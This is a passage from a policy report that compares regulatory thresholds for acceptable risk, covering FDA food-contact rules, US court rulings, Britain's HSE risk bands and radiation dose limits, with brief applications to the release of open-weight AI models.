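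The FDA's *Food Additives; Threshold of Regulation for Substances Used in Food-Contact Articles* (1995) sets out the reasoning. For 477 chemicals that cause cancer in animals, the agency collected the dose that gives tumours to half of the animals, after allowing for tumours that would have occurred anyway. A lower dose means a more potent carcinogen. The FDA plotted these doses on a logarithmic scale, found that they formed a bell-shaped curve, and used the curve to estimate how potent an untested substance would probably be if it turned out to cause cancer.

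The FDA set its threshold at 0.5 parts per billion because most of the 477 carcinogens would pose a risk of less than one in a million at that concentration. For example, suppose a chemical gives half of the animals tumours when it makes up 250 parts per million of their feed. If risk is proportional to dose, lowering the risk from one in two to one in a million means dividing the dose by 500,000, which gives 0.5 parts per billion. A person who eats and drinks 3 kilograms a day would take in 1.5 micrograms of a substance at that concentration.

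One company wanted the FDA to use the average of the 477 doses, which would have given a higher threshold. The agency refused because a few very weak carcinogens would dominate the average. If three chemicals cause tumours at doses of 1, 10 and 1,000, the average is 337, although two of the three cause tumours at far lower doses.

The threshold doesn't guarantee a risk below one in a million. The FDA had considered a limit ten times lower, at which a substance that proved to be a carcinogen would have an 85% chance of posing a risk below one in a million, but it judged 0.5 parts per billion a reasonable balance between caution and usefulness. The protection depends partly on most substances not causing cancer. If one untested substance in ten does, and four in ten of those are potent enough to pose a risk above one in a million at the threshold, then about 4% of the exempted substances would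 exceed that risk. The calculation also assumes that the 477 chemicals are typical of undiscovered carcinogens, which is hard to check.

The evidence was more reassuring for other kinds of harm. In two-year feeding studies of 220 chemicals, only five, all pesticides, had toxic effects below 1,000 parts per billion, and none had any below 100.

Because of the Delaney clause, the FDA could not extend the exemption to substances already known to cause cancer. It therefore allowed a substance of unknown danger at 0.5 parts per billion while refusing one with a known but tiny risk at the same level. It also declined for the time being to set a higher threshold for substances that had passed a two-year cancer test. A manufacturer relying on the exemption had little to gain from such a test and could lose the exemption if the animals developed tumours.

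The FDA did not let manufacturers grant themselves exemptions, because experts might disagree about how much of a substance would reach food. The agency could also revoke an exemption if new data raised doubts. It refused to apply the threshold to ingredients that manufacturers add to food on purpose, arguing that an ingredient's presence is never trivial if it is there to affect the food.

A later method, the threshold of toxicological concern, sets the limit for an untested chemical according to its structure. Toxicologists sort the chemical into one of three classes, ranging from simple molecules that the body easily breaks down to ones whose structure suggests toxicity or gives no reason to presume safety. In 1996 Ian Munro and colleagues collected no-effect doses for 613 chemicals tested on animals. For each class, they took the 5th percentile of these doses, divided it by the usual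 factor of 100, and multiplied by a body weight of 60 kg to get the limit.

| Class | Low-end no-effect dose (mg/kg a day) | Limit per person (micrograms a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple structure, low expected toxicity | 3.0 | 1,800 |
| Intermediate | 0.91 | 540 |
| Structure suggests toxicity or gives no reassurance | 0.15 | 90 |

A chemical normally needs no toxicity tests of its own if people take in less than the limit for its class. Chemicals whose structure suggests that they could damage DNA have a much lower limit of 0.15 micrograms a day, the same as the stricter threshold that the FDA had considered and rejected.

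In 1995 the FDA turned down requests to clear substances by structure or class. It pointed to dioxins, a group of 75 related compounds whose toxicity varies widely with the position of their chlorine atoms. The newer method accounts for such variation by starting from the more toxic members of each class and by excluding some groups altogether, including dioxins and chemicals similar to aflatoxin. This works well where toxicologists already know which groups are unusually dangerous, but it offers less protection against a new kind of dangerous chemical that appears harmless.

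### How many people are exposed

The main argument for a de minimis level is that regulators have limited attention. An agency that reviews every trace of glue has fewer scientists to study lead or air pollution. Reviews also cause delays, and manufacturers complained to the FDA that its backlog was holding up new packaging. Misplaced effort can be very expensive. Kelly cites estimates of up to a trillion dollars for cleaning up America's hazardous waste sites, which were near the top of the EPA's priorities even though its scientific advisers ranked them near the bottom of actual risks to the public.

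But the one-in-a-million figure is the risk to one person, and doesn't account for how many people are exposed. If 10,000 people live near a factory that gives each of them a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, the expected number of cancers is 0.01. If a food additive gives the same risk to 340 million people, the expected number is 340, or about five a year. It seems odd to treat both as negligible, and an agency that would investigate five deaths a year from a faulty toy needs a reason to ignore a dye expected to cause about five cancers a year.

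Regulators have not been consistent about whether the de minimis level depends on how many people are exposed. Travis and colleagues (1987) reviewed federal decisions about carcinogens. In an initial comparison of 58 cases, with exposed populations from 9,700 to 230 million, they found no strong correlation between the number of people exposed and the likelihood of regulation. Milvey had earlier concluded that the de minimis level did depend on population size. These findings describe agencies' past decisions and don't settle whether those decisions were right.

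One reply is that the estimated 340 cancers are an upper limit, since the straight-line assumption probably overstates the risk and the FDA assumed lifetime exposure. This argument is reasonable for a single substance with good data, but much weaker for a threshold covering thousands of untested substances, some of which will be more potent than expected.

Another reply is that a limit on individual risk is fairer, because it protects people in a small village as well as it protects people in a large city. If regulators considered only the total number of cancers, they could allow a factory to impose a risk of one in 1,000 on a village of 500 people, because the expected number of cancers would be just 0.5. This is a good reason to keep the individual limit, but an agency could add a second limit on the expected number of cases and require a product to meet both.

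Even together, the two limits would suit only harms that happen to people one at a time, such as cancers from packaging. Neither limit would show the risk of a single event that kills everyone exposed.

Defenders of a de minimis level can also say that preventing five cancers a year might not be worth the effort if the same scientists could prevent fifty by working on something else. They may well be right, but to show this, an agency has to estimate what its efforts would achieve elsewhere and what people would lose without the product, and a de minimis level was meant to spare it that work.

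## Acceptable risk as a decision about costs and benefits

The owner of a factory that emits a known carcinogen usually can't claim that the risk is trivial, and has to argue instead that the product is worth the risk or that reducing the risk further would cost too much. American courts worked out statute by statute how regulators should handle such arguments, while British officials drew up a single scheme for nearly all industrial hazards.

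### Two American rulings

In 1978 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but OSHA had not shown how much harm benzene did at the old limit. Under its policy on carcinogens, OSHA assumed that no level was safe unless industry could prove otherwise, and chose the lowest limit that companies could feasibly meet. The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980).

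Justice Stevens wrote for the US Supreme Court plurality, the largest group of justices on the winning side. They read Congress as wanting to eliminate significant harm, not promising absolute safety. OSHA therefore had to show that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk, and the plurality faulted it for shifting the burden of proof to industry.

Stevens gave two examples to illustrate "significant" risk. If a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. The plurality left OSHA to choose a level between these two figures, which differ by a factor of a million. However, the first figure is the risk from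 a single drink, while the second is the risk from regular exposure. Someone who drinks five glasses of water a day for 70 years has about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is about 1 in 7,800, far above the one in a million that the FDA treats as de minimis.

A finding of significant risk allows an agency to act, but doesn't determine how much it should reduce the risk. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to limit hazardous pollutants to a level that gave "an ample margin of safety". The EPA based its limit for vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastics, on what the available technology could achieve. An environmental group sued and won in the US Court of Appeals (*Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*, 1987).

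The judges required the EPA to first find a "safe" level by considering only health, because cost and feasibility "have no relevance to the preliminary determination of what is safe" (Judge Bork, quoted in Travis, 1988). The EPA could then consider both when deciding how much further to reduce emissions to allow for scientific uncertainty. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, the agency had broken the law by never determining what risk from vinyl chloride was acceptable. "Safe" did not have to mean free of risk, since people accept some risk whenever they drive a car.

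In 1988 the EPA asked for comments on several ways to define a safe level, including a cap on the expected number of cancers per year. The next year it applied the two steps to benzene emissions, which the Los Angeles Times (1989) called the agency's first attempt to satisfy the ruling. The EPA (1989) aimed to keep the lifetime risk for the most exposed person to no more than about one in 10,000, and to lower the risk to about one in a million for as many people as possible.

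Suppose a plant exposes its nearest neighbour to a lifetime cancer risk of 4 in 10,000 and 50,000 people further away to a risk of 8 in a million. The owner must first cut emissions by three-quarters, whatever the cost, which lowers the neighbour's risk to 1 in 10,000 and everyone else's to 2 in a million. A further filter would halve the remaining emissions, preventing 0.05 cancers over the lifetimes of the 50,000 people (50,000 × 0.000001). If the filter costs $50,000, each cancer prevented costs $1 million, and the EPA would have a good case for requiring it. If it costs $20 million, each cancer prevented costs $400 million, and the agency could reasonably leave the risk at 2 in a million.

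### Britain's three bands

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's main regulator of workplace safety, developed its scheme for nuclear power stations in 1988. HSE later noted that regulators were increasingly applying it to other major industrial risks. The fullest account is HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which sorts risks into three bands, rather like the green, yellow and red zones in some frameworks for open models. HSE suggests these boundaries for the yearly risk of death to one person:

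| Band | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 | above 1 in 10,000 |
| Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable | between the two limits | between the two limits |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | below 1 in a million |

A company must normally reduce a risk in the top band or stop the activity, whatever its benefits. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals, calls for action "almost irrespective of cost". In the middle band, people tolerate the risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity, but they expect the company to assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable, and review it periodically in case better controls are available. In the lowest band, HSE usually asks for nothing more, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions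 still applies.

The British figures are yearly risks, whereas the EPA's are lifetime risks. Over 70 years, a yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about 1 in 14,000, so the top of Britain's lowest band is close to the EPA's limit for the most exposed person. Britain's upper limit for the public adds up to about 1 in 140, some 70 times the EPA's. The gap is partly due to method, because the EPA counts cancers from particular sources of pollution and uses cautious estimates, while Britain counts deaths and compares its limits with realistic estimates.

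HSE admits its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000 the yearly death rate was about 1 in 13,000 in farming, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) and 1 in 21,000 in construction, both far below the limit for workers. A low average risk can also hide a problem. Domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million a year, which is low enough to count as broadly acceptable. But some of the deaths happened because landlords had skipped cheap safety checks on their tenants' heaters, so HSE took enforcement action.

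Most of the work therefore falls to the phrase "reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the courts held that an employer must weigh a risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a precaution only if there is a gross disproportion between them. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry summary of HSE's position, expresses the test as a formula. A company may decline a measure if

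**cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor**

where the disproportion factor is greater than 1 and depends on, among other things, how large the risk is.

HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001. It based the figure on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If the average person would pay £10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, 100,000 people would together pay £1 million to prevent one expected death. HSE doubled the value for deaths from cancer.

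Suppose a chemical works has a 1-in-2,000 yearly chance of an explosion that would kill ten workers, and a new valve would reduce it to 1 in 10,000. Over its 25-year life, the valve would prevent 10 × 0.0004 × 25 = 0.1 expected deaths, worth £100,000 if we ignore inflation and discounting. The valve costs £250,000, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. With a disproportion factor of 3, however, the company must spend up to £300,000, so it must install the valve. HSE does not consider whether the company can afford it. The calculation may also include other benefits that HSE lists, such as avoided evacuations and food bans.

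Companies seldom have to compare costs and risks explicitly, because HSE normally starts by checking whether they follow established good practice. This assumes that whoever wrote the practice balanced cost and risk correctly, which is reasonable for a familiar hazard such as scaffolding. A new hazard may have no established good practice, so the explicit comparison matters more, but the estimates behind it are also likely to be poor.

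The British figures have not changed recently, but the test of gross disproportion may change. HSE (2025) was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors and did not intend to change the scheme's principles. In November 2025, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) blamed risk aversion for some of the nuclear industry's high costs and delays, and recommended asking what is proportionate to the risk instead of what is grossly disproportionate. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, notes that Britain's highest court criticised the existing test in 2011 as "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". If a new test let companies weigh cost and benefit equally, the chemical works could refuse the £250,000 valve.

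The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) did not change the three bands. The government promised that a panel would define their terms for the nuclear industry by June, and that "grossly disproportionate" would have a legal definition by the end of the year. At the end of September, Wangmo's *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported that clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. The government still aims to finish all its reforms by the end of 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

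Draft guidance for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), repeats the 2001 figures but calls the lower boundary a "regulatory focus level". Under the draft, inspectors should not seek improvements when the risk is below this level and the estimate is credible. The consultation closed in September, and *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (nuclear-news, 2026) gave December as the expected date for the final version.

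### Limits on disasters

HSE set a separate limit on societal risk from accidents at a major industrial site. It treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is more than one in 5,000 a year.

To check a site against this limit, an engineer lists the possible accidents and works out how often one would kill at least a given number of people. Suppose a site could have three kinds of accident. One kills 5 people and happens once in 1,000 years, a second kills 60 once in 10,000 years, and a third kills 200 once in 50,000 years.

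| Deaths (N) | Yearly frequency of N or more deaths (F) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00002 = 0.00112 |
| 60 | 0.0001 + 0.00002 = 0.00012 |
| 200 | 0.00002 |

Plotting F against N gives the site's F/N curve. The curve never rises from left to right, because every accident that kills at least 200 people also kills at least 60. Only the two larger kinds of accident at this site kill 50 or more people. Their combined frequency is 0.00012 per year, or about once in 8,300 years, which is low enough for the site to pass.

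If the owner built an identical plant next door, the combined frequency would be 0.00024 a year, or about once in 4,200 years, and the enlarged site would fail. HSE applies the limit to installations that one company controls in one place, so if a different company built the second plant, both would pass, although the people living nearby would face the same danger.

HSE set a limit for only one size of accident, so extending it to larger accidents requires choosing how much rarer they must be. If accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, the limit for 500 deaths is once in 50,000 years. A regulator who particularly dreads disasters might require them to be a hundred times rarer, which gives once in 500,000 years. ONR's draft limits accidents that cause 100 or more radiation deaths, including later deaths, to once in 100,000 years, which is ten times stricter than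 extending HSE's limit by the first method.

The slope would matter for an open-weight model. The hypothetical release at the start of this report added a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills a thousand people. That risk is exactly on the gentler line and 20 times what the steeper one allows. HSE's criterion can't settle the matter, though, because HSE warned that it might not be valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums.

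The one-in-5,000 figure came from a political decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, which had a cluster of hazardous installations. Reports on their dangers reached Parliament, and ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE then used that level of risk as a guide for other sites.

### Inferring limits from what people already accept

The engineer Chauncey Starr had tried something similar on a larger scale in his 1969 paper *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*. He assumed that society had reached a roughly acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error, so accident statistics would reveal people's preferences. He estimated the deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing, flying and using electricity, and measured their benefit by what people spent on them or how much they added to people's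 income.

People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they chose, such as skiing, than from ones imposed on them, such as electricity generation. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people might accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They seemed to judge how much risk was acceptable by comparing it with the death rate from disease.

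Starr's distinction between chosen and imposed risks has held up better than his numbers. Otway and Cohen reanalysed the data in 1975 and found that the results depended too heavily on the assumptions and on how the data were handled. More fundamentally, accident statistics show only what people put up with, not what they would accept if they knew the danger and had other options. A miner may take a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby, and smokers in the 1930s had little idea of the risk.

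Travis and colleagues (1987) studied 132 American federal regulatory decisions about carcinogens. Agencies acted on every individual lifetime risk above about 4 in 1,000 and, with one exception, on none below one in a million. Population size alone had shown no strong link with regulation, but these thresholds shifted with the scale of the harm. When a substance threatened few people, agencies did not act on risks below about 1 in 10,000. When it threatened the whole population, they always acted on risks above about 3 in 10,000. For risks between the levels that always and never led to action, cost appeared to decide whether agencies regulated. They did so if saving a life cost less than about $2 million, and usually did not if it cost more.

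This is close to Britain's three bands, although no American law had set out such a scheme. The American ceiling of 4 in 1,000 over 70 years is about 1 in 17,500 a year, similar to Britain's 1 in 10,000. The agreement is some evidence that officials find this kind of scheme workable, but weaker evidence that the levels are right, because agencies borrow numbers from each other, as they had with one in a million.

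### Accepting options instead of risks

Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues objected to the search for an acceptable level of risk in their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981). They argued that people choose between options, each of which has costs and benefits as well as a risk. The risk that comes with the best option is acceptable only in the sense that the alternatives are worse. If someone later invents a safer option at the same price, the same risk stops being acceptable.

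HSE's advice on housing near chemical plants is consistent with the argument by Fischhoff and colleagues that the acceptability of a risk depends on the available options, not only on its size. HSE advises against most new housing where a resident's yearly risk of death would exceed 10 in a million, but it can tolerate a risk below 100 in a million for existing residents if the plant has taken all reasonably practicable precautions. On a street where the risk is 30 in a million, HSE would therefore oppose building new homes but could tolerate the same risk to families who already live there. HSE explains that refusing permission for homes that don't exist yet costs relatively little, whereas making an existing development safer can be very expensive.

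Britain's upper limit is harder to reconcile with the view of Fischhoff and colleagues, because it rules out a risk almost regardless of the benefits. A sufficiently terrible alternative might still change the answer, and HSE does allow exceptions, for instance for emergency crews who are saving lives. But a comparison of total costs and benefits can miss who bears the risk. The people who profit from a plant often don't live beside it, and a fixed limit protects the neighbours when everyone else would gain from exposing them. Fischhoff and colleagues could count unfairness among an option's costs, but someone would then have to weigh it in every case, probably under pressure from the plant's owner.

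The answer also depends on who chooses which options to compare. HSE does not expect a railway to consider whether higher fares would push passengers into cars, because the railway can't control how people travel. HSE leaves that wider comparison to the government. Suppose trains cause 0.2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres and cars cause 2. A safety system halves the rate for trains, but higher fares lead 10% of passengers to drive instead. For every billion kilometres these passengers travel, deaths on the railway fall from 0.2 to 0.09, but those who switched suffer 0.2 deaths on the road, so total deaths rise from 0.2 to 0.29.

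A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights could publish them now, wait until defenders have fixed the weaknesses that the model can find, publish a less capable version, or offer access only through its own servers. Suppose publication would add 0.01 expected deaths a year, and hosted access would add 0.001. If most users would be equally happy with hosted access, the extra 0.009 is hard to justify. But if the main users are hospitals that cannot send patient records to an outside company, hosted access may be of little use to them, and the same 0.01 could be acceptable given the benefit to them of having the weights.

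## Limits on added risk in radiation and nuclear safety

Everyone receives some radiation from rocks, food, cosmic rays and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground. The world average dose is about 2.4 millisieverts (mSv) a year. Sieverts measure dose adjusted for how much harm each kind of radiation does to the body. Regulators can do little about most natural radiation, so they limit what reactors, hospitals and other sources add to it. These rules are the closest precedent for a limit on the marginal risk of an open-weight model, because they set a number for how much can be added to an existing risk.

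### From 1 millisievert to 10 microsieverts

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body whose advice most countries follow, recommends that regulated sources together add no more than 1 mSv a year to the dose of any member of the public. Natural background and a patient's own medical treatment do not count towards the limit. When the ICRP chose this figure in 1990, it noted that natural sources other than radon also gave people about 1 mSv a year, and at least twice that in some places. The limit is therefore similar to differences in background that people barely notice when they move house. This comparison shows that the added dose is ordinary, but it does not show that the dose is safe, because natural radiation can also be harmful. The EPA attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States to radon.

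Under the ICRP's scheme, the dose from existing nuclear plants counts toward the limit of 1 mSv a year rather than as background. If a village already gets 0.8 mSv a year from one plant, a second plant can add at most 0.2 mSv.

Regulators also set a lower limit for each source, called a dose constraint, so that the first plant doesn't use up the whole allowance. The constraint is commonly about 0.3 mSv a year, the figure Britain applies to new sources. If three plants each gave the same villager 0.3 mSv, the total of 0.9 mSv would be within the public limit of 1 mSv, but a fourth would raise it to 1.2 mSv and exceed the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is less strict about totals because it applies its 1 mSv limit to each licensed operation separately. This protects people adequately only because few live close to several large sources.

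Operators must also keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below these limits. A limit combined with a duty to reduce doses further where the reduction is worth the cost works much like the upper two of Britain's three risk bands.

The lowest threshold is for exempting a radiation source from regulation. In 1988 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, advised regulators that they could exempt a source if it gave nobody more than about 10 microsieverts a year. That is a hundredth of the public limit, or about a day and a half of average natural background radiation. The IAEA thought a dose of some tens of microsieverts a year was trivial, and chose the lower figure for each source because one person might be exposed to several exempt sources. Household smoke detectors, many of which contain a little radioactive americium, give far lower doses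 than the exemption limit.

Regulators commonly convert these doses into risks by assuming a 5% chance of fatal cancer per sievert. Ten microsieverts is 0.00001 sieverts, so the yearly risk is 0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005, or one in 2 million.

| Added dose each year | Risk of fatal cancer from one year's dose | Risk from 70 years of such doses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mSv (public limit) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 290 |
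| 0.3 mSv (constraint on one source) | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 950 |
| 0.01 mSv (exemption) | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 29,000 |

Even the exemption level carries about 35 times the lifetime risk that the FDA treats as negligible. The 1 mSv limit carries a lifetime risk of 1 in 290, which is too high to count as negligible, so it is a limit on acceptable risk.

A tiny dose doesn't always qualify a product for exemption, because the product's benefit also matters. International standards reject frivolous uses of radioactive material, such as in toys and jewellery, however small the dose.

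### Counting everyone's dose

If risk is proportional to dose, spreading the same total dose over more people does not reduce the expected number of cancers. Suppose a repair inside a reactor exposes one worker to 100 mSv, twice the American yearly limit for workers. The operator could instead rotate ten workers through the job and give each 10 mSv. Everyone would be within the limit, but the expected number of fatal cancers would still be 0.005. According to *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, the NRC's July 2026 proposal to revise its radiation rules, operators do use extra workers to keep each worker within the limit.

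Collective dose is the sum of the doses to everyone exposed, measured in person-sieverts, so it accounts for small doses spread over many people. The IAEA's 1988 advice used it in a second test for exemption. One year of the activity should cause a collective dose of no more than about 1 person-sievert, unless the regulator has shown that exemption is the best option. One person-sievert corresponds to 0.05 expected cancer deaths.

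Using both tests, a regulator can distinguish a local source from a mass-market product. A laboratory that gives each of 100 neighbours 8 microsieverts a year causes a collective dose of 0.0008 person-sieverts and passes both tests. A consumer product that gives each of 50 million buyers 5 microsieverts a year passes the individual test by a wider margin, but it fails the collective test with a dose of 250 person-sieverts, which implies about 12 deaths a year. The FDA's one-in-a-million level has the same weakness as the individual test, because it does not account for the number of people exposed.

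In 2007 the ICRP warned against using collective dose to predict deaths from trivial doses to huge populations. If everyone on Earth received an extra microsievert a year, this method would predict about 400 deaths, but no study could confirm any of them. The IAEA dropped the collective-dose test from its exemption standards in 2014 and kept the individual-dose test. Such totals are poor forecasts, as the ICRP said, but they can still help a regulator compare two versions of a product, and omitting them amounts to assuming, also without confirmation, that there are no deaths.

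### Below regulatory concern

In July 1990 the NRC tried to make exemption a general policy, which it called "below regulatory concern". Congress had told it five years earlier to find a way of exempting slightly radioactive waste, and the agency extended the idea to consumer products, recycled metal and the clean-up of old sites.

The policy limited the dose from an exempted activity to 0.1 mSv a year for any one person, or 0.01 mSv if the activity would distribute radioactive material widely, as consumer products do. It also limited the collective dose to 10 person-sieverts a year, ten times the IAEA's figure. Assuming a 5% risk of death per sievert, these limits corresponded to yearly individual risks of 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 2 million, and to 0.5 expected deaths a year from each exempted activity. Applicants could exclude individual doses below 0.001 mSv from the collective total. They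 could therefore report a collective dose of zero for a product that gave 200 million people 0.0009 mSv each, although the actual total would be 180 person-sieverts.

The policy met fierce opposition. It would have allowed slightly radioactive waste to go to ordinary landfills and scrap from nuclear sites to end up in unlabeled household goods. Angry crowds attended the NRC's public meetings, and a number of states passed laws to keep such waste under control. In 1991 the NRC suspended the policy and tried to negotiate a consensus, but leading environmental groups refused to take part. Congress revoked the policy in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which also protected states' right to regulate the disposal of low-level waste that the NRC might exempt in future.

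The risks under the policy were arguably small. A return flight across the United States gives a passenger several times the yearly dose that the NRC would have allowed from a consumer product. But the passenger chose to fly and benefited from the trip, while someone living beside a landfill would have received a dose without being told, mostly so that a nuclear company could save money. Starr had identified this difference between chosen and imposed risks in 1969. Exemption would also have ended tracking of the material, so people could not have avoided it, or found it again if the risk estimates had proved too low.

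The episode suggests that an agency cannot obtain consent by calculating that a risk is small. People also wanted to know about the exposure, have some say in it and see who gained. Congress responded by leaving decisions about disposal to states, whose residents would live near the waste. The episode doesn't prove that people reject every small imposed risk. The loudest opponents may not have represented the public, and some opposed nuclear power altogether. Many of the same Americans had radioactive smoke detectors at home, and the NRC has continued to approve low-dose disposals case by case. A developer that relies on a small marginal risk faces the same objection about consent, because someone harmed by a criminal using an open-weight model would not have agreed to its release.

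### The dispute over low doses

Both the 5% figure and the case for ALARA depend on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk falls in a straight line to zero as the radiation dose does. The EPA makes the same assumption for many cancer-causing chemicals. Studies of atomic bomb survivors support a straight line down to about 100 mSv. Below that, cancers from other causes hide any effect. About 20% of Americans die of solid cancers, or about 20,000 in a group of 100,000. If each person in that group received 10 mSv, the model would predict 50 more deaths, but chance alone can easily change the total by 200.

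Critics of the model point out that cells repair damaged DNA, so the true risk at low doses may be lower than the line implies, or zero. Supporters reply that repair sometimes fails. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that published results from two large continuing studies of radiation workers support a roughly straight line for some cancers, even at low doses. In 2015 three petitions asked the NRC to abandon the model, partly on the theory that small doses are good for people. The agency rejected them in 2021 because it found no compelling evidence for that theory.

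On May 23, 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed limits instead (Executive Order 14300). That July, the Idaho National Laboratory, a government nuclear research centre, argued in a report for dropping ALARA and raising the dose limits for workers and the public. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power* that the Department of Energy has since stopped using ALARA at the facilities it oversees.

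The NRC published its own proposal on July 1, 2026. It kept the linear model because it found no accepted alternative ready for use in regulation. It also declined to set a dose below which radiation counts as harmless, citing a 2020 analysis which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. A threshold could still lie above the 1 mSv limit for the public, but the evidence cannot show that one does.

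The general limit for the public would stay at 1 mSv a year, although the NRC could approve higher limits case by case. It expects to do so mostly for short periods or small populations, since the same dose does more harm when more people receive it. The regulations would replace ALARA with a requirement that operators take stronger precautions as doses rise towards the limit.

The NRC's main complaint about ALARA is that it has no clear stopping point. Operators have come to feel that they must take every available step to reduce a dose, however small the gain. In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, Nieh, the NRC's chairman, defends the proposal, objecting to an open-ended expectation of further reductions and insisting that safety standards are not falling.

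ALARA has a possible stopping point, because NRC guidance values avoiding 0.01 person-sieverts at $5,200. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that comes to about $10 million for each cancer death prevented. A $50,000 shield that saves workers a total of 0.02 person-sieverts over its life costs $25,000 per 0.01 person-sieverts, so it is not worth buying. If it saved 0.2 person-sieverts, it would cost $2,500 per 0.01 and be worth buying. The NRC reports that companies generally spend well above its guideline figure and differ widely in how much they will pay. This is a good argument for making the figure binding but a weaker one for removing the duty to reduce doses, since under the linear model that the NRC has kept, doses below the limit still cause some cancers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*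 also stresses that the NRC confirmed the science on which ALARA rests.

Amir Bahadori, a health physicist at Kansas State University, told Nuclear News that ALARA was sound at its core but had been "consistently misinterpreted". Nicole Martinez, a health physicist at Clemson University, supported the graded approach but doubted that it would end subjectivity. The proposal would allow workers up to twice the yearly limit in one year if their five-year average stayed within it. Martinez objected to allowing this without a check on lifetime dose.

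The plan would also raise the constraint on emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year. The NRC calculates that someone who received the full dose for 70 years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of almost 9 in 10,000, compared with 3.5 in 10,000 under the current constraint. The agency calls both figures small beside the 2,000 in 10,000 who die of cancer anyway, but almost any single source would look small by that comparison. The new figure is about nine times the one-in-10,000 lifetime risk that the EPA aimed for in its benzene rules. The EPA would have to decide whether the higher constraint still gives the "ample margin of safety" that the Clean Air Act requires.

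Actual doses may change much less. When the EPA studied air emissions from 412 facilities for its earlier rules, most caused doses of no more than 0.01 mSv a year and none caused more than 0.1 mSv. Existing plants therefore have little need for a looser constraint, and the NRC estimates that the whole package would save industry only about $9.5 million a year. Bahadori thought that a slight rise in workers' doses could cancel out the savings if the workers asked for higher pay. The change could matter more for new reactor designs, whose developers could plan for higher emissions from the start.

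Operators would no longer have to analyse expected public doses below 0.25 mSv a year. That threshold is two and a half times the highest dose the NRC would have exempted in 1990, but the plants would still be licensed and inspected. Bahadori told Nuclear News that such a threshold was a good idea, but that the NRC should set the figure only after extensive consultation.

The public could comment until August 31, and officials expected to issue final rules in November, according to the American Institute of Physics. On October 22 the NRC finalised a different rule, on using test data from demonstration reactors. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls it the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order, which suggests that the radiation rule was still pending then.

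### How much risk a reactor may add

Dose limits work for routine emissions, which operators can measure. A reactor's worst danger is an accident that will probably never happen, so the NRC needed another way to say how much risk was tolerable. In 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and a few months after Chernobyl, it adopted two numerical safety goals, both relative to risks that people already face:

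- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of dying soon after a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The goals therefore allowed a plant to add a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million for accidental death and 1 in 500,000 for cancer death. The accident figure happens to equal the risk from 10 microsieverts of radiation.

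Unlike dose limits, these goals apply to average risk and do not bind individual plants. They are also set relative to the other risks people face. The rate of accidental death in the United States rose by more than half between 1986 and the early 2020s, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC recalculated its first goal from current statistics, the increase in overdose deaths could allow reactors to pose a greater risk. In practice, the NRC avoids this by using fixed numbers.

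The goals also leave out much of what people fear from a nuclear accident. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 forced more than 150,000 people from their homes but caused no early deaths from radiation. An accident like it would add almost nothing to the risk that the first goal limits.

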